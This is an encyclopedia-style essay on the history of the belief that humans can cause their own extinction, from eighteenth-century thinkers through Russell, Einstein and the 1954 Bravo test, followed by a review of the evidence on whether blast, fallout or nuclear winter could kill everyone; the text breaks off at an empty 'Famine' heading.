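# The idea that living people can end the human future: its origins and its critics

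## What the idea claims, and what people believed before 1945

The idea that living people can end the human future is the belief that humans now have the means to kill every member of their species, and so to prevent all later generations from existing. It spread in the decade after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons prompted it, though historians disagree over whether the atomic bombs of 1945 or the hydrogen-bomb tests of 1954 marked the real change. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the physicist Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race" (quoted in Beard and Bronson 2023, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*). European philosophers of the same years, including Karl Jaspers and Günther Anders, made this new power central to their writing on freedom and responsibility. Researchers have since extended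 the idea to dangers other than nuclear weapons, under the name of existential risk.

The idea is that people alive today can cause the death of every human being, that nobody could ever reverse it, and that everyone who would have lived later would go unborn. It combines four claims. The first is capacity, that something could kill all human beings by ordinary physical means. The second is agency, that the people who could do it are alive now, which excludes comets and distant descendants. The third is finality, that no survivor, god or later course of evolution would restore the species. The fourth is loss, which includes the later generations as well as the people killed. The first three are questions of fact. The fourth is a value judgement, and someone can accept all the facts and still deny it, as some writers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did.

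People held parts of the claim long before anyone held the whole. In 1773, for instance, the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated how likely a comet was to hit the Earth. Such a collision might have been able to end the human future, but people would not have caused it. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) includes Lalande's calculation in a timeline of the subject.

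### Extinction, collapse and the end of the world

Human extinction is the death of every human being. The collapse of civilisation, in which governments, cities and industry fail, could kill most people, but the survivors would have descendants, though probably fewer and poorer ones. The difference is easy to miss in writing about war, where "the end of civilisation" and "the end of mankind" often appear in the same paragraph. Collapse might also be permanent, though people would still be alive after it. Around 1930, as Moynihan reports, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane observed that if civilisation fell and humanity survived, nothing guaranteed that an advanced civilisation would arise again.

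Religious accounts of the end of the world differ in other ways. Stories of universal destruction are very old, and Beard and Bronson suggest that the Mesopotamian flood myth may be the oldest surviving story. In the religious versions, they argue, humanity always continues, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through a cycle of rebirth. Human sin may provoke the catastrophe, but a god carries it out, and the order that gives the catastrophe meaning survives it.

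Thinkers who left the gods out often still believed that nothing could be lost forever. In *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, Moynihan traces this belief to the principle of plenitude, the assumption that every real possibility comes about at some time. On that assumption, anything that vanishes must return, because its return remains possible. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but he also held that nature replaces everything it loses. When naturalists began to speculate about human extinction in the 1750s, many of them expected human beings to evolve again.

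Fossils did much to weaken this confidence. By 1800 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species, and in 1826 Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel in which a plague kills humanity while the rest of nature survives. But Moynihan finds that the belief that humanlike beings would inevitably evolve again was still strong in 1918. Educated people could therefore reasonably doubt finality, which looks like the most obvious of the four parts, less than 30 years before Hiroshima.

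### Ending humanity by common consent

Most of the first writers to imagine people deliberately ending humanity imagined it happening by agreement. Moynihan credits the Marquis de Sade, in books published from 1795 onward, with the earliest statement that human extinction would be desirable. Sade recommended sex that produces no children. He accepted that extinction would be permanent but denied that it would be a loss, and argued that our absence would make no difference to nature.

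The German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann (1842–1906) gave the idea a metaphysical basis. In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), he argued that a single unconscious being underlies everything that exists. In his view, its blind will created the world, and because willing always yields more pain than pleasure, the world is worse than no world at all. Consciousness evolved so that reason could one day turn the will against itself. Hartmann set three conditions for this to succeed. First, most of the spirit active in the universe must be gathered in humanity, so that a human refusal outweighs all other willing. Second, people must feel the misery of existence so deeply that the longing for non-being governs what they do. Third, peoples must be able to communicate well enough to reach "a simultaneous common resolve", which he thought technical progress could make possible.

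This is quite far from a forecast of the nuclear age, though it can sound like one. Hartmann placed the act in a remote future and was unsure whether humanity or some other species, perhaps on another planet, would perform it. He also thought that human extinction by itself would achieve nothing. If everyone gave up sex and the species died out, he argued, the Unconscious would take its next opportunity to create a new human being, and the misery would begin again. He thus shared the older confidence that nature replaces its losses, but as a pessimist he considered this bad. He thought only the end of the entire cosmos would be final, and he regarded that as a redemption. He therefore did not attribute the power to end the human future to living people or consider human extinction final, and he denied outright that the end would be a loss.

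Hartmann's account comes close to the later idea in one detail. He accepted that only part of humanity had to share the resolve, as long as that part contained more than half of the active spirit of the universe. The rest would disappear too, whatever they wanted, and he did not dwell on their consent.

The English moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) came to the subject through a problem about exceptions to moral rules. Immanuel Kant had taught that an action is right only if one could will everybody to act on the same principle. Celibacy seems to fail this test. Sidgwick (1907) wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" to a utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, if that utilitarian shares the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. But he did not think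 that each person who stays single therefore commits a small share of the crime. An army marching over a bridge may break it down, but nobody would conclude that a single traveller tends to destroy it. A person may choose celibacy with good reason to believe that most others will not, and Sidgwick saw no danger that they would, since people seemed if anything too inclined to have children.

Sidgwick had more of the claim than anyone else before 1945. In his example, a whole generation refuses to have children. People really are able to do this, the end would plainly be final, and he thought the loss so large that he ranked the refusal above every other crime. Nobody in that generation dies early, so whatever makes the refusal a crime must lie in the later lives that never happen. But his example lacked an agent who could do it. "Everyone" is an agent only in a weak sense, because no person,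 party or government could have made all the others refuse.

His case also shows that people could have ended humanity before the twentieth century, contrary to a common way of putting the post-war idea. Any generation could have done so by having no children. But nearly everyone would have had to take part, and a few dissenting couples in each region could have prevented it. It would also have been slow, and people could have changed their minds for decades, until the youngest women were past childbearing. Believers in the new power claim that a small number of people could now end humanity within hours or months, by killing, and without asking anyone else.

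The change affects the probability of ending the human future as well as the morality of doing so. When it requires everyone's participation, each additional person makes it less likely, but when any one of several holders of a weapon can start it, each additional holder makes it more likely. Sidgwick could rely on the average strength of an impulse across the whole species, but that average doesn't protect against the decisions of a few people.

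### Ending humanity by war

Omnicide, the killing of all human beings by some human beings, has its own early history, much of it in fiction. According to Moynihan, the first to describe it was the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky, who in 1844 imagined an overcrowded and exhausted humanity blowing itself up. Beard and Bronson call H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* arguably the first discussion of the danger from atomic weapons. These writers described what future people might do, but after the First World War some authors began to write that people then alive could destroy humanity.

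The most prominent of them was Winston Churchill. His essay *Shall We All Commit Suicide?* (Churchill, 1924) first appeared in *Nash's Pall Mall* magazine on 24 September 1924, according to *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question* (Freeman, 2010). Freeman cites the biographer Martin Gilbert's view that it made more impact than anything else Churchill wrote in that period. Churchill begins with the Stone Age, when people were too few, too well hidden and too quick for anyone to exterminate them with a club. This fairly explains why violence, unlike childlessness, had never been a way to end humanity. He then describes the growth of armies, the industrial killing of 1914–18 and the still larger campaign that the Allies had planned for 1919, and concludes that mankind now has "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination".

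The rest of the essay does not support that sentence. Churchill lists poison gas, plague, anthrax, crop blight, pilotless aircraft and a bomb the size of an orange that might carry the force of a thousand tons of explosive. Several of these were guesses about future research. He predicts that a war with such weapons would bring "an immeasurable diminution of the human race" if the sides are equal, and the enslavement of the weaker side if they are not. Both outcomes leave people alive. Elsewhere he fears that war will pulverise what remains of civilisation "without hope of repair", which would be a permanent collapse rather than extinction. He correctly identifies living people, acting through their governments, as the ones who could end humanity, and he seems to glimpse the finality when he writes that man is now Death's master "for one occasion only". He writes nothing about the people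 who would never be born, although he does appeal to a will to live that might belong to humanity as a whole.

Six years later Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, stated the idea most plainly. In *Civilization and Its Discontents*, Freud (1930) wrote that people had gained such control over the forces of nature that "they would have no difficulty in exterminating one another to the last man". He was describing extinction rather than collapse, brought about by living people who know they can cause it. He blamed this knowledge for much of the unrest and anxiety of his time. He hoped that Eros, the drive that binds people together, would hold its own against the drive to destroy. In 1931, as Hitler's rise was becoming visible, he added a last sentence asking who could foresee the result.

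Freud's remark counts against dating the belief from the bomb, since he reported it as common knowledge fifteen years earlier. But he gave no evidence that it was common, and he named no weapon. No weapon that existed in 1930 could have killed everyone. He also did not mention later generations. This was probably deliberate, because his subject was the discomfort of people then living, and a page earlier he had declined to give any opinion on the value of human civilisation.

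### The bombs and the existentialists

When Churchill and Freud wrote, no weapon could do what they described. Churchill had some idea where one might come from. In "Fifty Years Hence", a later essay in the same collection, he explained that if the hydrogen atoms in a pound of water could combine to form helium, they would drive a thousand-horsepower engine for a year. He wrote that scientists knew the energy existed and were looking for the match to light the bonfire.

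Nuclear fission turned out to be the way to release the energy in atoms on a large scale. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of certain kinds of uranium or plutonium, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. In a bomb, this chain reaction takes about a millionth of a second. The two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945 worked this way, each with the force of roughly 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. A thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat heavy forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse into helium. Designers can keep adding fuel, so its power has no obvious limit. The first full-scale American test, in 1952, was several hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But the blast from any one bomb has a limited range, so a war could kill everyone only through effects that spread further. In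 the 1950s, scientists worried most about fallout, the radioactive particles that return to the ground after an explosion, sometimes far from it.

The bombs fell when existentialism was the most fashionable philosophy in Paris. Its writers disagreed about a great deal, but they agreed that people have no ready-made nature or purpose and become who they are by choosing. Jean-Paul Sartre's formula for this was that existence precedes essence. Such freedom is a burden, because even a person who obeys a church, a party or a custom has chosen to obey and has to answer for it. The existentialists also connected death with choice. Martin Heidegger, whose *Being and Time* (1927) influenced most of the others, argued that nobody can die in another's place, and that people who face this fact have to decide what their limited time is for. Nor did these writers appeal to providence. Sartre and Albert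 Camus were atheists, and Jaspers, who was not, denied that faith could assure anyone about how history would turn out.

These ideas were easy to extend from a person to a species that might die by its own choice with no god to prevent it. They did not fit exactly, because existentialists before 1945 had analysed the death of an individual, which left other people behind to continue or abandon what that person had begun.

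## When people came to believe that humanity could be ended

Two days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Camus wrote in an editorial that people now had to choose between "collective suicide" and an intelligent use of science. Sartre made a similar claim that October. In *Nuclear existentialism*, Bousquet (2024) finds it striking that both men saw the prospect of the species' suicide in the two bombs dropped on Japan. He thinks this became conceivable in practice only after thermonuclear bombs had multiplied explosive power a thousandfold and the superpowers had built the arsenals of the mid-1960s.

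The philosopher and historian Émile Torres thinks that almost nobody in 1945 connected the bomb with human extinction. In *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, Torres (2023) dates the belief that humanity could be ended to 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb code-named Castle Bravo. According to Torres, there were hardly any references to human extinction before the test, and they were nearly everywhere straight afterwards.

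The alarm of August 1945 is weak evidence that people already believed humanity could be ended, because writers use phrases about doom loosely. Three days after Hiroshima, *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), an editorial in New Zealand's Southland Times, described the new weapon as "a threat to the whole human race", and American newsreels included talk of doomsday. A better test is whether people expected anyone to be left. Torres quotes an army lieutenant whom an Ohio newspaper asked in 1946 about the next major war. The lieutenant said he didn't know what it would look like, but that in the war after that they would be using spears. His answer is about as gloomy as the editorial, but it implies that some people would survive.

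### The Bravo test

The hydrogen-bomb test of 1952 had released about ten megatons (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT), but it had changed little about how people wrote about nuclear war. The Bravo test was different because it went wrong in public.

Physicists expected about 6 megatons and got about 15, roughly a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. Fast neutrons broke up the heavier kind, which the designers had assumed would contribute almost nothing, and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The bomb therefore had much more usable fuel than they had counted on. It also produced a great deal of radioactive debris, most of it from a third stage in which the fusion set off more fission, according to the editorial commentary on Russell's *Man's Peril* (1954).

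The fireball grew more than three miles wide and threw some ten million tons of pulverised coral into the air. The coral fell as white flakes, coated with fission products, over roughly 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. Some of it landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the zone that American officials had declared dangerous. By evening the men had nausea, vomiting and headaches, the first signs of radiation sickness. All 23 had received a dose of radiation, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died later that year. Their catch was radioactive, and the Japanese government had tons of fish destroyed over the following months. The fallout also reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders, whom the Americans evacuated. The United States Atomic Energy Commission played down the damage and refused to disclose what the fallout contained, since that would have helped others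 work out the bomb's design. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, hinted in private that the *Lucky Dragon* was a "Red spy outfit".

Until then most people had thought of nuclear war as something that happened to cities. According to an American civil defence booklet of 1955, which Torres quotes, anyone who lived a few miles from a likely target could feel safe from the bombing before the facts about Bravo came out. The tests of 1954 showed that deadly fallout could travel nearly 200 miles, and instruments picked up traces of it in Australia, India, the United States and Europe. To conclude that fallout could cause human extinction, one still had to assume that a large number of such bombs would spread a lethal dose over the whole planet, and in 1954 nobody knew whether they would.

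### Bertrand Russell before and after Bravo

Torres's strongest evidence comes from Bertrand Russell, who wrote about nuclear war before and after the date. He began his first article on 9 August 1945 and heard about Nagasaki while he was writing it. Russell (1945), in *The Atomic Bomb*, warned that without a little common sense "we shall all perish". Yet he expected the next war to destroy all large cities, laboratories and centres of government, leaving a world of "small independent agricultural communities" living on local produce, as in the Dark Ages. He found some comfort in this, because such communities would presumably be unable to make more bombs. Three weeks later, in a letter listed in BRACERS (1945), the catalogue of his correspondence, he predicted a war between the United States and the Soviet Union that would begin with the total destruction of London. At this stage Russell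 was using the language of extinction to describe what he expected to be a collapse.

On 23 December 1954 Russell gave the radio talk *Man's Peril* on the BBC, to an audience of six or seven million. He now described the loss of London, New York and Moscow as a minor disaster, from which the world might recover in a few centuries. He thought radioactive dust was the greater danger. A war with hydrogen bombs, he said, was "quite likely to put an end to the human race", including people in neutral countries. He cited what "we now know, especially since the Bikini test", about how far the destruction could spread. In nine years his worst case had changed from a world of farming villages to the death of everyone, mainly, he said, because of the Bravo test at Bikini.

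Russell's statements in between fit the thesis less well. In November 1945, as the Bertrand Russell Research Centre notes, he told the House of Lords to expect a fusion bomb. In December 1947 the author and former diplomat Harold Nicolson heard him lecture in London and wrote about it in his weekly column. According to Nicolson's *Marginal Comment* (1947), Russell said that germ warfare would wipe out all animal and plant life, and that even without it the atomic bomb would exterminate the human race. Once two or three nations had dropped enough bombs on each other, he said, radioactive clouds would drift across the earth. This is essentially the fear of 1954, expressed more than six years earlier, when there were only fission bombs. But Nicolson also mentions that a few Patagonians and some Eskimos might survive, which would make this a forecast of collapse rather than extinction. It is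 hard to tell whether the inconsistency was Russell's or Nicolson's.

In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, Russell wrote that one of three things would happen before the end of the century unless something unforeseeable occurred. The first was the end of human life, and the others were a return to barbarism and a single world government. None of them happened, as UnHerd (2021) pointed out, but the essay shows that Russell considered extinction a serious possibility four years before the Bravo test. The test made him much more confident of the idea and gave him an example that a radio audience could follow.

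He may have been more confident than his evidence allowed. He told his listeners that the best authorities were unanimous, and he quoted three: the retired air force commanders Sir John Slessor and Sir Philip Joubert, and the nerve physiologist Lord Adrian. Slessor's remark that a world war would be "general suicide" appeared in print on 11 February 1954, more than two weeks before Bravo, so it can't have reflected anything learned from the test. Both commanders also hoped that the hydrogen bomb would keep the peace.

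Russell then reworked the talk into a statement for scientists to sign, and weakened it. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) says, in the full text published by the Pugwash organisation of scientists, that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly" end the human race (some printings leave out "quite"). It puts the most powerful bomb that could then be built at 2,500 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, down from 25,000 in the broadcast. The American physicist Ralph Lapp had observed in May 1954 that the law of diminishing returns would apply to bombs above the lower figure. The broadcast had ended with a choice between a new paradise and universal death, but the manifesto changed the second option to "the risk of universal death".

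Eleven people signed, including Einstein, who did so days before he died. Adrian refused, although Russell had quoted him on the air, and Russell later called this his most personal disappointment in the affair. The cautious wording probably better reflects what leading scientists were willing to sign in 1955. They considered extinction possible but did not claim it was likely.

### Warnings before 1954

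Long before this, some specialists had considered that humanity might end by accident, and speculation about it began before the bomb existed. In an extract from the book *Human Extinction*, Torres (2023) describes how the discovery of radioactive decay led to worries about a chain reaction that would spread through the whole planet and turn its elements into helium. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller made the worry more specific. He asked whether a fission bomb, which would be hotter than anything on Earth, might make the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea fuse and start a fire that would burn around the world.

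Such a fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos laboratory, soon concluded that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Using assumptions that favoured the fire, they compared the energy released when pairs of nitrogen nuclei fuse with the energy the hot gas would radiate away, and found that the losses were larger at every temperature. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

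Arthur Compton, one of the directors of the bomb project, later recalled that when J. Robert Oppenheimer first brought him the problem, he thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He published this in 1956, after Bravo, so hindsight may have coloured it. But the fear was real, and some version of it reached the public almost at once. In his article of August 1945, Russell mentions that scientists had been afraid of destroying "the whole planet", and lists this among the difficulties they had since overcome. The episode shows that a few physicists took human extinction seriously in 1942, but not that they thought people had acquired a lasting power to cause it, because they concluded that the bomb could not do it.

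The hydrogen bomb was harder to dismiss as a threat to humanity. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission advised against a crash programme to build one. Oppenheimer, who chaired the committee, and five other members signed a statement of their reasons. They were alarmed that a few very large bombs might have radioactive effects across the globe. They also saw no upper limit to the bomb's power, and concluded that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate, stronger statement, in which they called the existence of such a weapon "a danger to humanity as a whole".

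Neither statement quite predicts extinction. Genocide is the destruction of a people, and a danger to humanity might fall short of ending it. But Russell's 1954 argument rested on worldwide radioactivity and enormous bombs, and the committee had considered the two together more than four years earlier. The public did not know this because the government kept the reports secret until the 1970s.

Einstein's views changed much as Russell's did. In a 1945 article, *Control of Atomic Bomb*, he guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but would leave enough thinking people and enough books to restore civilisation. By *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), he expected little of civilisation to survive, though he saw no need to imagine the Earth exploding like a star. On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Within two weeks,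 Einstein warned on Eleanor Roosevelt's television programme that if the work succeeded, it would become technically possible to poison the atmosphere with radioactivity and so destroy all life on Earth.

Later in February, in a radio discussion with Bethe and others, the physicist Leo Szilard asked how much heavy hydrogen it would take to kill everyone on purpose. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, the year after he read Wells's novel about atomic bombs. He now described using the neutrons from a fusion explosion to make a substance that stays radioactive for years, long enough to drift around the world and settle everywhere before it decays. Ordinary cobalt turns into such a substance when it absorbs neutrons, and the device became known as the cobalt bomb. Szilard estimated that it would take about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen. His device would cause extinction by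 design, rather than as the side effect of war that Russell and Einstein feared. He offered the idea as a warning, and nobody is known to have built such a bomb.

In 1950, two of the best-known scientists in the world told large broadcast audiences that humanity could annihilate itself, and they identified fallout as the means. Torres's claim that people first regarded this as a real possibility in 1954 is therefore hard to maintain. It is still defensible to say that such warnings remained unusual until the Bravo test in 1954, after which people could connect them with a sick crew and a radioactive catch.

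### What the public believed

The published texts that Torres relies on show what authors and editors thought worth printing, which may differ from what most people believed. Polls would be better evidence, but the results are sparse and inconsistent. In a study of American opinion from the late 1940s, later republished by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Eberhart (2020) found that nearly everyone had heard of the bomb and few doubted its power. Eberhart treated whether people feared the bomb as a separate question. A Gallup poll of 1950 supposedly found that 19 per cent of Americans thought another world war would mean "an end to mankind". The source is *Inevitable Human Race Goes to War Again* (2022), a web page with a garbled text, so the figure needs checking. If it is right, about one American in five believed this four years before Bravo, although some of them may have meant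 the end of civilisation.

Bravo did not produce an obvious panic either. In the summer of 1954 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer led a poll of 6,500 Americans. The Harvard Crimson's *Not Many Worry About War* reported that only 8 per cent worried most about war and other world problems, while an overwhelming majority worried about personal ones. This doesn't settle what they believed, since a person can expect a world war to kill everyone and still worry more about personal problems. Russell's own testimony is stronger evidence against a sudden change in 1954. Nearly ten months after the test, he told his listeners that the general public "still thinks in terms of the obliteration of cities". The talk brought him what he called an avalanche of letters, mostly sympathetic, and the manifesto appeared in newspapers around the world. Public belief seems to have grown over several years, with Bravo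 near the beginning.

The belief therefore has no single date. Writers, including Freud in 1930, stated the idea before any weapon could make it true. In 1942 a few physicists considered whether humanity could be ended by accident and rejected the possibility. Camus connected the idea to the atomic bomb in August 1945, and specialists began to treat it as a lasting danger in 1949 and 1950 because of the hydrogen bomb. For the wider public, 1954 is a reasonable date for the start of the change, though this does not mean that most people were convinced by the end of that year.

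People who later came to believe that humanity could be ended often dated the belief back to Hiroshima. Torres writes that Günther Anders connected the power to kill all of humankind with thermonuclear weapons. Yet in 1958 Anders proposed a calendar that started in 1945, and wrote that he was living in "the Year 13 of the Calamity". Torres admits to having once assumed that the belief began with Hiroshima too.

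### The word "omnicide"

For years the usual word for such an act was suicide. Camus wrote of collective suicide and Slessor of general suicide, and in a letter to the BBC Russell described his talk as an appeal to turn back from "universal suicide". The word fits badly because people who kill themselves choose to die, while most victims of the war Russell feared would have had no say. Many would have lived in countries that took no part. The advisory committee's word, genocide, distinguishes the killers from the killed, but it refers to the destruction of a particular people rather than all of humanity.

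In 1959 the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan wrote in *The New Yorker* that "we are now equipped for a new crime, as yet untitled". He suggested calling it omnicide, "the murder of everyone". Torres, who traces the word's history, credits the American philosopher John Somerville with making it better known in the 1980s. Somerville defined omnicide as "the annihilation of all human beings by some human beings", and placed it last in a series, after suicide, infanticide, homicide and genocide. In another definition he added that the killers would die too. Both definitions require killers, so they exclude Sidgwick's case, in which everyone refuses to have children. Neither definition mentions later generations.

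## Whether nuclear war could kill everyone

Russell, Jaspers and Anders wrote that hydrogen bombs could well kill every human being, and much of what they concluded about responsibility assumed that people were able to commit omnicide. The evidence gathered since suggests that a large nuclear war could kill billions of people but would probably leave some alive. Scientists still disagree widely about how far the climate would cool, though, and few have studied fallout recently.

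Whether humanity goes extinct depends mainly on what happens to the last few thousand people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led a 2025 study of ways humanity could end. In an article about the study, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he writes that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000. For each way nuclear war kills, the question is therefore whether it would reach the people who live farthest from the targets and have the most food.

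### Blast and fire

At the start of 2026 nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired. Russia and the United States owned more than 10,000 of the 12,187. At the height of the Cold War the world total was around 70,000.

For the explosions alone to kill everyone, each of today's warheads would have to kill almost 700,000 people on average. Estimates of deaths from the Hiroshima bomb range from 60,000 to over 200,000. Most modern warheads are much more powerful, but few places have 700,000 people close together, and commanders would aim many of the weapons at missile silos, airfields and submarine bases.

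Campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s nevertheless often claimed that the superpowers could kill everyone several times over, a capacity they called overkill. In *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982), Brian Martin, an Australian scientist who sympathised with the peace movement but criticised it, worked out where such figures seemed to come from. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 13,000 tonnes of high explosive and killed perhaps 130,000 people, or ten for every tonne. At that rate, the 6,500 megatons that Martin took as a high figure for a full-scale war would kill 65 billion people, more than twelve times the world's population at the time. But a bomb a thousand times as powerful could have killed at most the 250,000 or so people who lived in Hiroshima, not 130 million. When Martin redid the sum on that basis, he got a death toll of less than a twenty-fifth of humanity.

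He estimated that a war using most of the bombs then in existence, with cities among the targets, would kill 400 to 450 million people directly. He thought starvation and epidemics might kill several hundred million more, mainly in the countries under attack. That would leave about four billion people, in South and Central America, Africa, the Middle East, the Indian subcontinent, South-East Asia, Australasia and much of China. The explosions would still spare most of these places, but India and Pakistan now have well over 300 warheads between them.

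### Fallout

Russell and Einstein feared fallout more than blast. To kill everyone, fallout would have to reach every inhabited place while still strong enough to kill, and stay that strong longer than people could shelter from it. Radioactive decay makes this difficult. As a rule of thumb, the radiation from fresh fallout drops to a tenth of its strength with each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two days it is about a hundredth as strong as after one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. The heavier debris comes down within a day or so and can kill people far downwind, as the Bravo test showed. The finer particles that travel around the world can take months or years to fall, and by then most of their radioactivity has gone.

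Martin therefore expected worldwide fallout to cause cancers and genetic defects, perhaps harming tens of millions of people over several decades, but not to threaten the species. He had found only two substantial arguments that nuclear war could cause extinction, and both depended on radiation. Ernest Sternglass had proposed that strontium-90, a long-lived product of fission, would cause fatal genetic damage, but hardly any other scientists agreed. Bernard Feld had calculated that a large enough mass of warheads would release enough radiation to kill everyone. According to Martin, this would have taken at least ten times the stockpiles of the time, and even then the fallout would have fallen unevenly and missed many people. Today's stockpiles are much smaller. Vermeer's team also concluded that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

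Some weapons could be designed to produce longer-lived fallout, such as Szilard's hypothetical cobalt bomb. Attacks on nuclear power stations could also spread longer-lived material than bombs do, and Martin accepted that this might raise the number of deaths significantly. He thought survivors would most likely be in the Southern Hemisphere, away from most targets, but he also named Portugal, Ireland and British Columbia, which would lie upwind of the attacks.

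The evidence is rather old. When the US Congress asked for a new review of the environmental effects of nuclear war, it excluded fallout from the review. A new study would still be unlikely to reverse the conclusion, because the arsenals have shrunk and nobody disputes how fast fission products decay.

### Nuclear winter

Scientists recognised only in the 1980s that the greatest danger to people far from the targets is nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that would follow if soot from fires blocked sunlight. Nuclear explosions can start many fires at once, and where there is enough fuel these may merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot high into the atmosphere. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but there is almost no rain in the stratosphere, which begins roughly ten kilometres up, so soot that gets there can block sunlight for years.

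In 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first calculations of nuclear war's effects on the climate in *Science*, starting a debate that lasted the rest of the decade (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2024). They simulated wars of different sizes using a single vertical column of air, which left out winds and seasons. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C.

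A companion paper by Paul Ehrlich and a group of mostly biologists, including Sagan, considered the effects on living things. Survivors of the explosions would face cold, darkness, hunger and radiation all at the same time, and the Southern Hemisphere might also be affected. The group concluded that it could not rule out human extinction, but did not estimate how likely it was. Sagan (1983) complained in *Foreign Affairs* that some policymakers dismissed such claims as alarmist or irrelevant.

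These papers did much to undermine Martin's figures. In *The global health effects of nuclear war* (Martin 1982), he had mentioned that smoke might cut sunlight over the middle of the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more for a few months. He had also warned that scientists would probably discover further hazards. But he had assumed that the climate would change over years or decades, slowly enough for most people to survive, whereas in the new calculations the cold came within weeks.

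The first results were too severe. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, in which the oceans supplied heat to the land, and found much milder cooling, later called nuclear autumn. Research then almost stopped until the 2000s, when Alan Robock of Rutgers University and others resumed it with modern climate models. In their worst case, a war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026), a submission to a United Nations panel, reports that such simulations show cooling in both hemispheres that begins within weeks and peaks two to three years after the war.

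The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Most of the debate concerns a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs of roughly Hiroshima size. Robock's collaborators had assumed that about five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires themselves. In one case they gave off about 3.2 million tonnes of soot, but only 0.2 million reached the stratosphere, and the cooling was slight, brief and mostly around the Arctic.

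Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had used a suburb of Atlanta as its model city, which has far less to burn than the centre of a large South Asian city. They also complained that outsiders could not easily get the data and code to check the result. The Los Alamos team then tried a much higher fuel load. The simulated fires produced nearly 24 million tonnes of soot, but about 6 per cent of it, or 1.5 million tonnes, reached the stratosphere, roughly the same share as before. So the two groups disagree about how high the smoke would rise as well as how much there would be. G. D. Hess, who compared their work in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), likewise attributed their opposite conclusions to different assumptions about the soot and the kind of fire.

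*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), by a third group, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues, examined the same 100 bombs and reached a result between the other two. According to ZME Science, it found that the world would cool by 1 to 1.5 °C if dense city centres burned, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. The climate effect therefore depends heavily on the fuel in modern cities, which nobody has measured well. According to Jehn's summary, published estimates of how burnable cities are range from values that make nuclear winter impossible to values that guarantee it.

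The most authoritative recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee did no modelling of its own and did not predict the effects of any particular war. It found that uncertainty is especially large for fires and soot and for human behaviour, and accumulates at each step between them. The committee also thought that many earlier studies had used unrealistically large wars, with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, or had assumed that countries would fire everything they had. It thought countries were more likely to fire about half, and its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as still divided after the review appeared. The review neither supports certainty that nuclear war would cause extinction nor rules extinction out.

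A nuclear winter would kill everyone only if the pessimists were right about the soot and if the cold and darkness lasted until no group of people anywhere could grow, catch or store enough to eat. Robock, a leading pessimist about soot, thinks extinction is unlikely, according to an article from the Federation of American Scientists. Another article on the federation's site, *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, compares nuclear winter to the meteor strike that killed the dinosaurs, but claims only that "most humans" would die. Vermeer's team rejected the comparison because even bombing the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor did.

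### Famine

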